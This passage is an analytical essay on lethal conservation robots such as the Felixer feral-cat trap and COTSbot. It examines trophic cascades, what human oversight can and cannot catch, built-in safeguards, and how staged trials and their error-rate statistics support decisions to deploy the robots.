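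On Little Barrier Island in New Zealand, cats and Pacific rats both preyed on Cook's petrel, a seabird that nests in burrows. Managers eradicated the cats by 1980 and the rats in 2004. Rayner and colleagues (2007), in *Spatial heterogeneity of mesopredator release within an oceanic island system*, compared the petrels' breeding success in the three periods:

| Predators on the island | Approximate share of breeding attempts that succeeded |
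|---|---|
| Cats and rats | 32% |
| Rats only | 9% |
| Neither | 59% |

The petrels' breeding success fell after the cats were removed, probably because the rats, with no cats to limit them, took more eggs and chicks. The recovery after the rats had gone strengthens that explanation, since a general decline in the petrels' food would not have ended when managers killed the rats. The rats did more damage at some elevations than at others. Breeding success also does not account for the adult petrels that cats had been killing, so the first eradication may have helped the population in some way even while fewer chicks survived.

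The case of Macquarie Island, halfway between Tasmania and Antarctica, is more disputed. Rabbits were destroying the island's vegetation, so in 1978 managers introduced the Myxoma virus, which is lethal to rabbits, and their numbers fell sharply. Cats were still killing large numbers of seabirds, so managers began removing them in 1985 and removed the last one in 2000. The rabbits then multiplied again. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom et al., 2009) used vegetation plots and satellite images to show that plant cover had changed across nearly 40 per cent of the island by 2007. It concluded that the cats had been keeping rabbit numbers down and that removing them had led to the damage, which was expected to cost more than A$24 million to repair.

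Dowding and colleagues replied in the same journal that year, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, that Bergstrom's team had overstated how much the cats had controlled the rabbits. Managers released less of the virus at about the time the cats disappeared, so the rabbits could have recovered because fewer caught the disease. If so, removing the cats might have done little harm by itself, and the lesson of Macquarie would be to keep up the virus releases.

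Bergstrom and colleagues tested this explanation in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* by comparing virus releases and the presence of cats with two sets of estimates of rabbit numbers from 1991 to 2006. The virus had a small but significant effect with the lower estimates and no significant effect with the higher ones. The presence of cats was highly significant with both. They stood by their conclusion but agreed with their critics that islands with several invasive species need careful study before, during and after any removal.

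The reply makes a cascade the more likely explanation but does not settle the matter, because the cats disappeared only once, on one island. Anything else that changed at about the same time and favoured rabbits would look like an effect of losing the cats. Little Barrier had a later reversal that helped separate the causes, but Macquarie did not. Managers later eradicated Macquarie's rabbits, rats and mice, and declared the island free of them in 2014. Both sides could agree that an island with cats, rabbits and a rabbit disease needs a plan for all three.

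The two islands show what can happen when people remove a predator but leave its prey or competitors in place, though they are not evidence of what robots have done. Neither case shows that managers should have kept the cats, since cats were killing native birds on both islands and eradicating the remaining pests later brought clear benefits.

### What a robot might add

A robot could worsen a cascade by removing animals faster than managers can observe the consequences. Suppose an island has 10,000 rabbits, which would increase by 30 per cent a year without cats, and enough cats to eat the yearly surplus of 3,000. If a robot removes all the cats at the start, there are about 22,000 rabbits after three years. If hunters instead remove a tenth of the original cats at the start of each year, there are about 12,000 rabbits after three years, and 70 per cent of the cats remain. The managers have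 seen the rabbits increase by a fifth and can start controlling them before removing more cats. The example simplifies by assuming that each cat always eats the same number of rabbits.

Removing cats quickly also gives them less time to kill birds. On Macquarie, removing them all took 15 years. The danger is in removing them quickly without preparing for the rabbits.

Persistence matters most when few targets remain. People tend to trap less as catches fall, because each visit costs money and finds fewer animals. A Felixer costs little to leave running and will still fire at the last cat. That is useful if the plan is eradication, but if the plan is to leave a few cats, as in part of the Strzelecki trial, someone has to remember to switch the device off.

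The third difference is that the objective is fixed. A Felixer's rule uses the size, shape and speed of the animal in front of it, and does not account for how many rabbits or rats live nearby. Its photographs could still help managers spot a cascade. The devices in the Strzelecki trial recorded thousands of passes by mice, and a steady rise in such passes after cats became scarce would be a warning. Someone would have to count the passes and compare the trend with a place where cats remained, because desert rodents also multiply after rain.

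A robot makes it easier to continue without looking, but people can make the same mistake. The staff on Macquarie also had a fixed objective, to remove every cat, and they were on the island and could see the rabbits. A robot could even reduce the risk if its developers trained it to act on both the predator and the species likely to increase, so that managers could remove them together.

Rillig, Armitage and colleagues take the concern furthest in *Algorithmically-controlled ecosystems and biodiversity*. They define an algorithmically controlled ecosystem as one that contains robots or has at least one key process or property controlled by machines or algorithms. They worry that malfunctioning machines could affect neighbouring ecosystems, which they call spillover. For example, a heavily controlled area could become a sink, where animals keep arriving from outside and dying, so that the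 surrounding population shrinks too. They also raise the possibility of tipping points, levels of machine control beyond which an ecosystem suddenly changes.

Rillig and colleagues present this theory as a list of open questions, without data from any ecosystem. Their definition is broad enough to include a paddock with a single Felixer, although they treat machine influence as a matter of degree. They consider most natural ecosystems unlikely to come under noteworthy machine control in the foreseeable future, and expect it to happen first on farms and in cities. The sink is the most plausible of their mechanisms for a lethal robot, because it requires only that animals keep moving into an area where the device keeps killing them. Managers may want this for feral cats, but it becomes a harm if the device also keeps killing a native species that wanders in from an adjacent reserve.

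Direct evidence is scarce partly because few robots act on ecosystems in ways that would produce it. Qi, Gadd and colleagues, in *Biodiversity research requires more motors in the mud, air and water*, found 1,155 papers on the use of drones and other uncrewed vehicles in biodiversity research up to 2023 and read a random fifth in full. Most of the machines carried cameras or other sensors. Equipment to sample, collect or release material appeared in 17 per cent of the studies of ground and underwater robots and 3 per cent of the drone studies, and much of it was for taking samples. Trials of lethal robots have also tended to be too short to provide this evidence. The South Australian Felixer trial lasted long enough to count dead cats but not to follow the rabbits through a full year without cats.

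## What human oversight catches and what it misses

A person can prevent a robot's mistake only if they learn of it in time and recognise it as a mistake. Approval before each action, live supervision and later review differ mainly in how early the person can spot a mistake. In all three, the person checks actions one at a time, which does little to prevent harm that builds up slowly. For example, if a robot shoots cats, rats may increase once the cats are gone, even if each shot was correct on its own.

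### Approving each action

A ranger who had to approve each Felixer shot from a picture could stop the device from shooting a kangaroo, but approval would come too late for it to hit its intended target. Pedler and colleagues traced one miss in the Strzelecki trial to a delay of only 60 milliseconds, and a person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button in response to an expected signal. The workload would be small, since at the trial's firing rate 100 devices would need six or seven approvals a night. The HAND trap avoids the problem of delay because a person can still release the animal after the net has dropped.

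COTSbot could wait a minute for a person's answer, because the starfish would still be there. Sending the picture is harder, because untethered underwater vehicles mostly communicate by sound, which travels much further than radio in seawater but carries little data. If an acoustic link carried 10,000 bits a second, a compressed photograph of 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, would take 80 seconds to arrive, while the robot tried to hold its position in the current. Sending every image from a camera that takes three or four a second, like the one on the towed sled, would need a link nearly 300 times as fast.

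Light can carry far more data than sound, but only over short distances and in clear water. A robot without a cable could instead send a small cropped image of each suspected starfish. At 5 kilobytes, the image would arrive in four seconds, but the supervisor might not be able to tell whether the spines in it belonged to a starfish or a coral.

A supervisor may approve a robot's mistake even when the picture is good. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked people recruited online to look for a T among similar shapes while a simulated algorithm drew a box around its choice. In one experiment, the algorithm was right between 50 and 95 per cent of the time. People were less likely to notice its errors when its accuracy was very high. They were much better at spotting a box around the wrong letter than a target with no box.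 That difference is partly reassuring for a lethal robot, because the supervisor's main task is to reject a wrong animal that the robot has picked out. However, the participants were searching for letters at their own pace, and their mistakes had no lethal consequences.

Wrong proposals from a good robot are also rare, and people tend to overlook rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one picture in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. Wrong firings were even rarer in the Strzelecki trial, at about 4 per cent of all firings. A ranger should do far better than the students, because a kangaroo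 is much easier to tell from a cat than one blood cell is from another, but the same bias could still make a ranger too ready to approve the robot's proposals.

Adding supervisors does not necessarily help. If each of three people has the same independent chance *p* of being right, the chance that a majority is right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is higher than *p* only when *p* is above one half. When *p* is 48.9 per cent, as it was for the students, the result is slightly lower, at 48.4 per cent. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined the students' real answers. For pictures in which one cell in ten was cancerous, the miss rate rose when they moved from a single judgment to a majority of seven. In most other conditions, combining answers reduced errors.

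The researchers also tested a remedy on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20 per cent of the images that needed labels. People also labelled practice images, for which they learned the right answer, and for some groups the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in these from 20 to 50 per cent. Those groups missed fewer cancerous cells. A manager could do the same by mixing old pictures of misidentified wallabies and bilbies into a supervisor's queue and telling the supervisor afterwards which ones they had approved.

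### Watching the robot work

A supervisor who approves each of a robot's actions can stop a mistake by doing nothing, but one who only watches has to intervene. If the supervisor falls asleep or the connection drops, a robot that needs approval waits, while one that is only being watched carries on, unless its developers have programmed it to stop when the connection drops.

A supervisor also has little time to intervene. COTSbot takes about five seconds to drop, inject and rise, so someone watching over a cable would have perhaps two seconds before the needle went in. A stop command is small enough to send over a slow acoustic link, but the image that would prompt it could not arrive in time. Nobody could react before a Felixer fires, so a supervisor could at most prevent the next shot.

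That would demand a lot of attention for a small benefit. At the Strzelecki rate, a person watching 100 Felixers would see a wrong firing about once every four nights. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a similar problem in military crews who look for threats on the seabed. They deploy and monitor autonomous vehicles at sea before they start inspecting the images, so they may already have been awake for a long time. Fatigue and lack of sleep make it harder to stay alert during a long search. A crew that supervised a starfish robot through the night would be in much the same position.

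*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little direction) weakens the skills that oversight requires, and that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events when they most need those skills. The argument is about software and may not apply to the rangers Reardon-Smith studied, who still prepare sites, modify equipment and follow the local animals closely. It seems more likely to apply to someone hired only to watch a screen, who might never see the animals in the field. A manager could check for this loss of skill by planting known errors and counting how many the supervisor catches.

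### Reading the records a month later

Until someone reviews its photographs, a Felixer in live mode can repeat a mistake. The Strzelecki devices made 11 wrong firings in 4,642 trap-nights, or about one in 422. A hundred such devices would work 3,000 trap-nights in a 30-day month, so with monthly reviews:

wrong firings between reviews = 3,000 ÷ 422 ≈ 7

The estimate assumes that every device works every night, that all of them are placed among animals and terrain like those of the Strzelecki Desert, and that nobody learns of a wrong firing before the review. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 11 errors. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 13 wrong firings a month.

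The number of trap-nights is uncertain too. Pedler and colleagues' table of faults lists 5,324 available nights and 1,063 lost nights, which leaves 4,261. Neither 5,324 nor 4,261 matches 4,642, and the paper does not explain the difference. Using those figures instead changes the estimate to between six and eight.

Weekly reviews would reduce the number of wrong firings between reviews to fewer than two, but the yearly total of about 87 would fall only if reviewers acted on what they found, for example by moving a device or tightening its setting. Review therefore works best against recurring errors. If the ground in front of one device washed away and it began firing at a wallaby every third night, a monthly review would find about ten such shots and a weekly review two or three. A reviewer who finds a single shot at a bilby, however, may have nothing obvious to correct.

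Reviewing the photographs takes less time than collecting them. A hundred devices would fire about 200 times a month, and the Strzelecki team identified what was in front of the device for all 304 firings in its trial. But the Felixers in the trial stored their records on USB drives, which staff then had to upload. *Man versus machine* describes a system that avoids this delay by using 4G-connected cameras and image-recognition software to make each detection available to staff as soon as a camera records the target species. At sites with mobile coverage, a Felixer with the same connection could send a photograph of every shot, and a ranger who saw a wallaby in one could switch the device off the next morning.

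Searching for cats that the devices failed to shoot is much more work, because someone has to look at every pass, or about 11,000 a month for 100 devices. *Man versus machine* found the software faster and more accurate than people, who missed animals when they were tired, bored or rushing, or when they looked too briefly at dark images. It therefore makes sense to let software sort the pictures, but a manager should use a different classifier from the one in the robot. If the robot's classifier labelled a bush turkey as a cat in the field, it would probably do the same in the office, and the manager would count the error as a success.

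### The same mistake at every site

Every Felixer with the same software and settings applies the same rule, so an animal that one device mistakes for a cat is at risk wherever it passes another. *Felixer™ Feral Cat Grooming Trap Study* (Bettink, Townsend and Durack, 2023) tested devices in photo-only mode on farms and reserves around Dryandra Woodland National Park in Western Australia. The devices made no errors with native animals but classified sheep as targets in eight of 683 passes, and all eight were lambs. Trials on Kangaroo Island, in a different state, had already found that lambs were at risk. The overall error rate for sheep was 1.2 per cent, but the rate for lambs alone must be higher because some of the 683 passes were by adult sheep.

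Bettink and colleagues write that their Felixers have an AI camera as well as lasers. All eight errors came from a pilot study with one device. If that device had the camera, the camera did not prevent the errors.

Shared software makes the worst case much worse, even if it does not produce more errors on average. Suppose any given program has a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes a device mistake bush turkeys for cats and shoot them. If 100 devices each ran an independently developed program, an average of two would have the flaw, and the chance of all 100 having it would be negligible. If they all ran the same program, the average would still be two, but there would be a 2 per cent chance that all 100 had the flaw and a 98 per cent chance that none did.

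The same applies to updates. The manufacturer issued 11 during the Strzelecki trial, partly to reduce non-target firings. A good update improves every device that receives it, but if an update made wrong firings five times as common, 100 devices would produce about 35 of them before the first monthly review. If only five devices received the update before that review, they would produce about two.

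A shared design also lets users at every site learn from an error at one. Felixer users upload their images to a national database, which the pesticide regulator makes a condition of use, according to Bettink and colleagues. A mistake too rare for any one landholder to notice may stand out among thousands of passes from across the country. This only helps, though, if someone labels the pictures correctly and then changes the software or tells other users.

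### The work behind an unattended machine

Reardon-Smith reports that users do not find Felixers "set and forget", and the Strzelecki trial shows how much work the devices can require. Of the 13 devices in Pedler and colleagues' table, four lost no nights to faults, while one of the new AI models was out of action for 88 of its 112 nights. Across all the devices, about a fifth of the available nights were lost. Trigger latches seized up in the dust, chargers and solar panels failed, and staff sent every unit back to the manufacturer at least once. Some of these problems eased during the trial, for example after graphite replaced an oil-based lubricant.

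Most of these faults were expensive rather than dangerous, because a device that stops working harms neither cats nor other wildlife. Pedler and colleagues say the devices needed frequent checks by trained staff. On each visit, staff could also notice uneven ground or collect the photographs. If future models break down less often, staff may visit less often, and a wrong firing could go unnoticed for longer.

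The Felixers also saved less labour than might be expected of autonomous robots, and at this site they were not clearly cheaper than having a person make every decision. The team estimated that the robots cost A$274 for each cat they fired at in July 2023 and A$597 in August. A professional shooter, who looked at each animal before pulling the trigger, cost A$299 per cat in August and A$571 in October, when cats were scarcer. The comparison is rough because both methods drew on the same cat population and not every cat that a Felixer shot at died. The robots' main advantage was that they could work all year and in any weather.

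Monitoring the surrounding wildlife takes even more effort. The Strzelecki team used a separate set of 30 cameras to track cat and kangaroo numbers. A pilot study had shown that a denser array would take more than 100,000 images a month, mostly of kangaroos and their relatives, and staff could not have sorted these by hand quickly enough to adjust the control programme. Even the 30 cameras took 3.5 million photographs. If they ran for the full 30 months, that is about 117,000 a month, so the smaller array does not seem to have avoided the problem. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of AI for wildlife cameras, also concludes that checking every image by hand is too slow for many management decisions. A manager can therefore check every shot a device fires fairly easily, but may still learn too late that rabbit numbers are rising.

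### Limits that work when nobody is watching

Since people will often be absent, managers also rely on limits built into the device or its schedule. Each of these limits some failures and leaves others:

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth tag | Shots at tagged pets | Shots at wildlife and at pets without a working tag |
| Cartridge cap | A long run of wrong shots between visits | Every shot until the cartridges run out |
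| Shorter range | Errors that happen mostly at a distance | Errors close to the device |
| Seasonal shutdown | Errors with young or breeding animals | Errors during the rest of the year |
| Conservative setting | Errors with animals that barely fit the rule | Errors with animals that fit it well, and more missed cats |
| Declining to act when unsure | Doubtful identifications | Confident mistakes |

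Bluetooth tags are meant to protect pet cats from Felixers. Better species recognition would not protect them, because a Felixer that fires at a pet cat has identified the species correctly. When a tag comes within 30 metres, the device switches off for a minute. Bettink and colleagues tested this on two pet cats at one property. The Felixer classified the cats as targets ten times while they were wearing tags, and the tag would have blocked the shot every time. With only ten passes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, and repeated passes by two cats are weaker evidence than single passes by ten different cats.

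The tests on dogs show even less about whether tags block shots, because the Felixer never classified a dog as a target, with or without a tag. The researchers tested several breeds, including pugs and a Chihuahua, but *Feral cat management tool*, an Australian guidance page for land managers, warns that older models may pose an unacceptable risk to small dogs and puppies.

One of the two cats lost its collar and tag during the trial. The device cannot distinguish a pet that has lost its tag from a feral cat, so the safeguard fails without warning. Bettink and colleagues therefore recommend keeping pet cats in enclosures. In New South Wales, the EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* requires anyone who arms a Felixer to give landholders within a kilometre at least 72 hours' notice and advise them to restrain their pets. None of these measures protects wild animals,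 which have no owners to notify and which few people could tag.

The cartridge cap limits the damage whatever causes the error. According to *Feral cat management tool*, the national regulator allows users to load only ten of a Felixer's 20 cartridges at a time unless monthly servicing is impractical. In the Strzelecki trial, each device fired about twice a month on average, so ten would normally be enough. If hares or lambs began to set the device off repeatedly, it would stop after ten shots instead of 20. The exception weakens the cap at remote sites, where a device may hold all 20 cartridges and people may take longer to review its records. The cap also applies to each device separately, so 100 devices with a shared fault could still fire 1,000 times.

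A two-metre range limit would have prevented all the lamb errors around Dryandra. Most of the lambs were more than 3.5 metres from the device and the rest were two to three metres away, while the devices recognised cats best at half a metre to two metres. Managers can get some of this benefit by placing a Felixer where a bank or fence keeps animals within two metres. But eight errors from one pilot study are a weak basis for a general rule, and a lamb that walked closer might still pass the laser tests.

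Bettink and colleagues suggest fencing lambs out or switching the device off while the lambs are small. Neither measure depends on where the lambs walk. *Feral cat management tool* similarly warns managers not to use live mode during the whelping season in areas with protected dingo populations. An automatic calendar could switch the device off with nobody present, but it would do so too late in a year when the young arrived early. Feral cats could also hunt near the device while it was off.

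Conservative settings reduced firings at kangaroos in the Strzelecki Desert but did little to reduce those at hares in Victoria, and they made the devices miss more cats. A manager who wants both fewer firings at non-target animals and faster cat control therefore has to add devices, and each added device leads to more passes by non-target animals.

Declining to act when unsure works only if the robot's uncertainty reflects its real chance of being wrong. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of automated species identification in Colombia, explains that a classifier may assign an unfamiliar animal to the most similar category it has, unless its developers include an "unknown" option. Even with that option, the classifier would label an unfamiliar animal a cat if it scored highly as one. If the robot photographs doubtful animals instead of acting, as COTSbot's designers intended, a person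 can label the pictures and developers can use them in training.

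## Staged trials and what they can prove

A staged trial is a sequence of tests in which a robot gains more freedom to act only after meeting a stated condition in the previous stage. This lets developers find errors while they are still harmless, such as when a robot that is only classifying photographs mistakes a wallaby for a cat. Managers and regulators also use the trial's error rates to decide whether the robot may act alone. But each rate reflects the animals, ground, season and software of one trial, and a small trial can miss errors that are common enough to matter.

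### What each stage adds

A full sequence has six stages:

| Stage | What developers can learn for the first time | What they still cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded images | Whether the software can separate the species in existing pictures | How the robot's own sensors respond to living animals |
| Captive animals | How the sensors respond to a known species as it moves | Which animals will turn up in the field |
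| Photo-only use in the field | How often the robot would act on each local species | What happens to an animal after the robot acts |
| Human-confirmed action | Whether the action works, and how many proposals a person has to refuse | What the robot does when nobody corrects it |
| Restricted live use | How many animals the robot hits, and how the survivors behave | Errors too rare for a small trial to catch |
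| Wider use | Rare errors, faults common to many devices, changes in the ecosystem | Anything that nobody monitors |

Few robots go through every stage. A Felixer has only a fraction of a second to fire, so nobody can approve each shot beforehand, and it goes straight from photo-only mode to live mode. Managers can make this large step smaller by restricting the first live stage to a few devices, the strictest setting or a place without vulnerable species. Starfish move slowly enough for a person to approve each injection, so COTSbot's developers could include an approval stage.

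### COTSbot on the reef

COTSbot's developers planned to go from training its software on recorded images to having it kill starfish autonomously in less than a year. They had spent six months on the training when QUT (2015) announced, on 2 September 2015, that the robot had completed its first sea trials in Moreton Bay, which tested its mechanical parts and navigation. Later that month, the team would test it on living starfish on the Great Barrier Reef, with a person verifying each identification before the robot could inject. In December, it would work the reef autonomously.

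Testing the mechanics first made sense, because a robot with faulty navigation can hit coral however well it recognises starfish.

The researchers ran the stage with human approval and also a stage in which the robot injected starfish by itself. According to Cosmos, they "monitored its autonomous efforts" after it had worked well under supervision. Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2016) also describes field trials in which the robot navigated, detected starfish and killed them autonomously, and ScienceAlert reported that the reef trials had succeeded.

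None of this shows that COTSbot ever worked on a reef with nobody watching, or that its autonomous work began in December 2015 as planned. "Autonomous" can mean that nobody approved the injections or that nobody was watching, and the Cosmos account supports only the first meaning. QUT describes COTSbot as one of a class of robots that carry out missions without a tether and with minimal human interaction, but that describes its design rather than a trial.

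The condition for moving to autonomous injection is also vague. In its announcement, QUT did not specify what error rate the robot had to achieve before it could inject without human approval. Developers who set the standard only after seeing the results can easily persuade themselves to accept a disappointing rate.

### The Felixer's route to registration

The Felixer took longer. Researchers published its first pen trials in 2014 and later tested it in the field in photo-only mode. Live trials followed under a permit from the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA), the national pesticide regulator.

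New South Wales set its own conditions in the NSW Environment Protection Authority's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge Trial) Order 2020* (2020). Users had to complete training, and a senior official of the National Parks and Wildlife Service had to approve each location in writing. Staff had to check the devices at least every two months, or every four months in remote areas that vehicles could not reach. Breaking the order carried a maximum penalty of A$60,000 for an individual and A$120,000 for a corporation.

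The order also required users to report any non-target animal that a cartridge killed, but it did not require them to report every shot at a non-target animal. Deaths are hard to detect. If a wombat licked off the gel and died in its burrow, staff might have a photograph of the shot but no known death to report. Because the device already photographs these shots, requiring users to report all of them would give the regulator more information for little extra work.

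The first live use of the Felixer in New South Wales began in the Strzelecki Desert in March 2021, after an extended photo-only trial. Pedler and colleagues say the parks service allowed only the conservative setting for the first 24 months, then let them use the standard setting for the last six. The APVMA registered the Felixer nationally in late 2022, while the state was still restricting the trial. It is unclear whether the restriction applied everywhere, because the researchers list the standard and aggressive settings for their work inside the fenced reserve, some of it done between September and November 2022.

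The restriction probably spared some kangaroos, since the device proved more likely to fire at them on the standard setting. It also left much less evidence about that setting. A live stage run on a cautious setting mainly tests that setting, so a manager who then loosens it is starting a new stage.

A 2022 order from the NSW EPA covers both cartridges that the APVMA has registered and those it allows under permit. By then the device was moving from trials into regular use, although its poison remained tightly restricted.

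### Three years in the jarrah forest

The trial in Western Australia's southern jarrah forest followed the stages more fully. *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) describes tests between June 2020 and March 2023 in an area with many threatened mammals, including the numbat, a small marsupial active by day; the chuditch, or western quoll; and the woylie, a critically endangered bettong. All the devices were laser models without an AI camera.

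The team first compared the 8 milligrams of 1080 in a cartridge with the LD50 for each species. For eight native species, less than one cartridge would give an average adult the LD50, but the team judged all eight very unlikely targets, mainly because of their size and shape.

Nobody had tested a Felixer on numbats, so the researchers put two devices at Perth Zoo for six days. The captive numbats passed them 793 times, and the devices made no errors. In the forest, the devices recorded numbats only 75 times in more than 4,100 trap-nights, so a field trial alone would have taken decades to record as many passes. The team also ran two devices in photo-only mode in a predator-free sanctuary to record woylies and tammar wallabies passing.

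The larger field trials followed, with up to eight devices at a time. Across all the tests, the results were:

| Setting and mode | Passes by identified non-targets | Classified as targets | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, photo-only | 2,186 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Conservative, live | 2,110 | 0 | 0% |
| Standard, photo-only | 2,088 | 21 | 1.01% |
| Standard, live | 1,645 | 7 | 0.43% |

Woylies accounted for 18 of the 29 errors. The others involved five western grey kangaroos, five tammar wallabies and one western brush wallaby.

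Before using the standard setting live, the researchers returned to photo-only mode to test it for ten weeks at Central Perup, the last of the four main sites. They then moved one device away from a spot where woylies were especially active. The error rate at the site fell from 0.92 per cent in photo-only mode to 0.43 per cent in live mode. Chance or the change of season could explain part of the fall, but a photo-only stage should work this way, letting researchers act on errors before they harm any animal.

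The live stage showed where the gel landed, which photographs of unfired devices could not. When the devices fired at four woylies, the gel touched only part of each animal's tail, so none received a full dose. One cat survived after the gel hit its face instead of its side.

The devices also recognised cats less often in live mode. On the conservative setting, they classified cats as targets in 13 of 25 photo-only passes but 25 of 80 live ones. Wayne and colleagues suspect that in photo-only mode the same cats repeatedly walked past in a way that suited the sensors and were counted each time. In live mode, such a cat dies or stays away after the first shot. A photo-only trial can therefore overstate how well the robot will recognise its target, and repeated passes by one woylie could inflate the count of errors in the same way.

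Only live use over a large area could show whether the devices reduced the number of cats. The team hoped to remove at least 60 per cent of the cats from areas of about 14,000 hectares. Cat activity fell significantly relative to a comparison area in only one of four trials, and in that trial it stayed roughly level at the treated site while rising at the comparison site. New cats can move in quickly. The devices' effectiveness also matters for safety, because a manager who accepts some wrong firings needs to know what the devices achieve in return.

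The researchers did not repeat the photo-only stage at every site. They list none for Lake Muir, where they used the conservative setting live. Wildlife cameras recorded quokkas, another small marsupial, 4,624 times at Lake Muir but never at North Perup, the site of the main conservative photo-only trial. The Felixers were therefore probably already live when quokkas first encountered them in this study. The risk was small, because the devices made no errors in 47 quokka passes and an average adult would need about 15 cartridges to reach the LD50. Skipping the photo-only stage could have been a serious risk for a less tolerant species.

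The official two-page summary *Felixer™ grooming trap trials for conservation in the jarrah forest* (Wayne, Maxwell and colleagues, 2023) makes the results sound firmer than they are. It states that none of more than 9,000 native animals came to harm, but the counts in the full report give about 8,000 passes by identified native animals, many of them presumably repeat visits. The live devices fired at seven animals, and the conclusion that these were unharmed rests on their species' tolerance of 1080 and on photographs, not on examinations. That conclusion is still likely to be right, because an average adult of any of these species would need at least seven cartridges to reach the LD50.

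Felixers also compared well with the alternatives. When experienced staff set leghold traps on raised platforms in the same region, 45 per cent of the non-target animals they caught suffered injuries and 12 per cent died. In a baiting trial, non-target animals took between 67 and 88 per cent of the baits.

### Two weeks and half a per cent

Under the current guidance in *Feral cat management tool*, managers must run a Felixer in photo-only mode for at least two weeks before loading it with poison, and some jurisdictions require longer. Managers must not use it live if it has misidentified more than 0.5 per cent of "off-target species" as targets.

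That wording could mean a limit for each species or one for all of them together. The APVMA's 2023 leaflet for the Felixer, which Wayne and colleagues quote, settles the question by giving the calculation:

pooled error rate = false firings on all non-targets ÷ images of all non-targets

The limit is therefore pooled across species. According to Wayne and colleagues, the APVMA also exempts some species with a high tolerance of 1080, including woylies and western grey kangaroos. On the standard setting in photo-only mode, the error rate across all species was 1.01 per cent, twice the limit, but excluding errors with exempt species reduced it to 0.19 per cent.

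Wayne and colleagues left the exempt species' errors out of the error count but kept their passes in the total. If they had excluded both, the rate would have been four errors in 1,005 passes, or 0.40 per cent, which is still within the limit but much closer to it. At Yackelup, where they had deliberately placed devices beside thickets full of tammar wallabies, the rate was 1.5 per cent even by their method.

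They recommend exempting Western Australian tammar wallabies and western brush wallabies too. Every error in the trial would then involve an exempt species, so the rate would be zero for every setting and mode. The reasoning is sound if a single shot cannot kill the animal, but it depends on accurate tolerance figures. Published LD50 figures for common wombats differ about eightfold, so a regulator could exempt a species by mistake.

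Pooling causes a more serious problem with rare animals. Suppose that 1,000 non-target animals pass a device and 20 of them are Tasmanian devils, which the device misidentifies 23 per cent of the time, as in the Tasmanian trial. If it makes no other errors:

20 × 0.23 = 4.6 errors, and 4.6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.46%

The device meets the limit, yet once it is live it will fire in nearly one in four devil passes. Most adult devils should survive one cartridge, but the pooled rate could also mask a high error rate for wombats, which may not survive. If 40 of the 1,000 animals were wombats and the device misidentified 12 per cent of them, those errors alone would give a pooled rate of 0.48 per cent.

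A manager could also meet the limit without making the device any safer. If a flock of magpies kept landing in front of the sensors, each bird would add a correct answer and lower the error rate. A separate limit for each vulnerable species would prevent this, but it would need far more data.

### How many passes are enough?

A trial with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If a device misidentifies a species in 0.5 per cent of passes, and the passes are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* passes is:

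(1 − 0.005)ⁿ

A manager needs about 598 passes without an error to say with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below 0.5 per cent, because at a rate of 0.5 per cent the chance of that many error-free passes is just under 5 per cent. If one error occurs, the number of passes needed rises to about 950.

Few species in the jarrah forest reached that number in three years. Only woylies, brushtail possums, numbats and tammar wallabies passed the devices more than 598 times, and fewer still did so on any one setting. For three species with no errors at all, the passes rule out only error rates above these:

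| Species and setting | Passes | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbat, conservative | 837 | 0.36% |
| Numbat, standard | 31 | 9.2% |
| Chuditch, conservative | 178 | 1.7% |
| Chuditch, standard | 325 | 0.92% |
| Quokka, conservative | 47 | 6.2% |

Nearly all the numbat passes on the conservative setting came from the zoo, where the researchers had set a minimum of 100 passes to establish safety. Even without an error, 100 passes would have left error rates of up to 3 per cent plausible, so it was fortunate that they got nearly eight times as many. The numbat figures therefore give strong reassurance about the conservative setting. But the team later switched to the standard setting, which they had not used at the zoo, and ran it live in a forest with numbats.

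The true rates are probably much lower than these upper limits. Chuditch, for example, have short legs, and the laser rule is good at excluding short-legged animals. However, the calculation treats every pass as independent, and 793 passes by a few captive numbats are weaker evidence about numbats in general than 793 passes by different animals would be.

The two-week minimum looks very short by this standard. Outside the zoo, the forest devices recorded about 1.7 identified non-target animals a night, or about 24 in two weeks. At that rate, one device would need nearly a year to record 598.

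With only 24 passes, one error involving a non-exempt species gives a rate of about 4 per cent, so the device meets the limit of half a per cent only if it makes no such errors. A device with a true error rate of 2 per cent, four times the limit, still has about a 62 per cent chance of passing. The manager could get a better estimate by combining records from several devices at the same site. A fortnight is long enough to find a badly placed device or a common animal that regularly sets it off, but too short to show that the error rate is below the limit.

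### No wrong firings in 601 trap-nights

The same caution applies to the AI Felixer in the Strzelecki Desert, which never fired at a non-target in 601 trap-nights. The older laser models made 11 wrong firings in 4,723 trap-nights. If the AI model were no better, the number of wrong firings to expect would be:

601 × 11 ÷ 4,723 ≈ 1.4

If the camera made no difference, the expected number of wrong firings would be 1.4, and the AI model would still have a clean record about 25 per cent of the time. The record is even compatible with a wrong-firing rate twice that of the older models. Ruling out the older models' rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1,290 trap-nights without a wrong firing.

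The mismatch in Pedler and colleagues' trap-night totals has little effect on this result. If the calculation leaves out the nights each model lost to faults, the chance is about 23 per cent.

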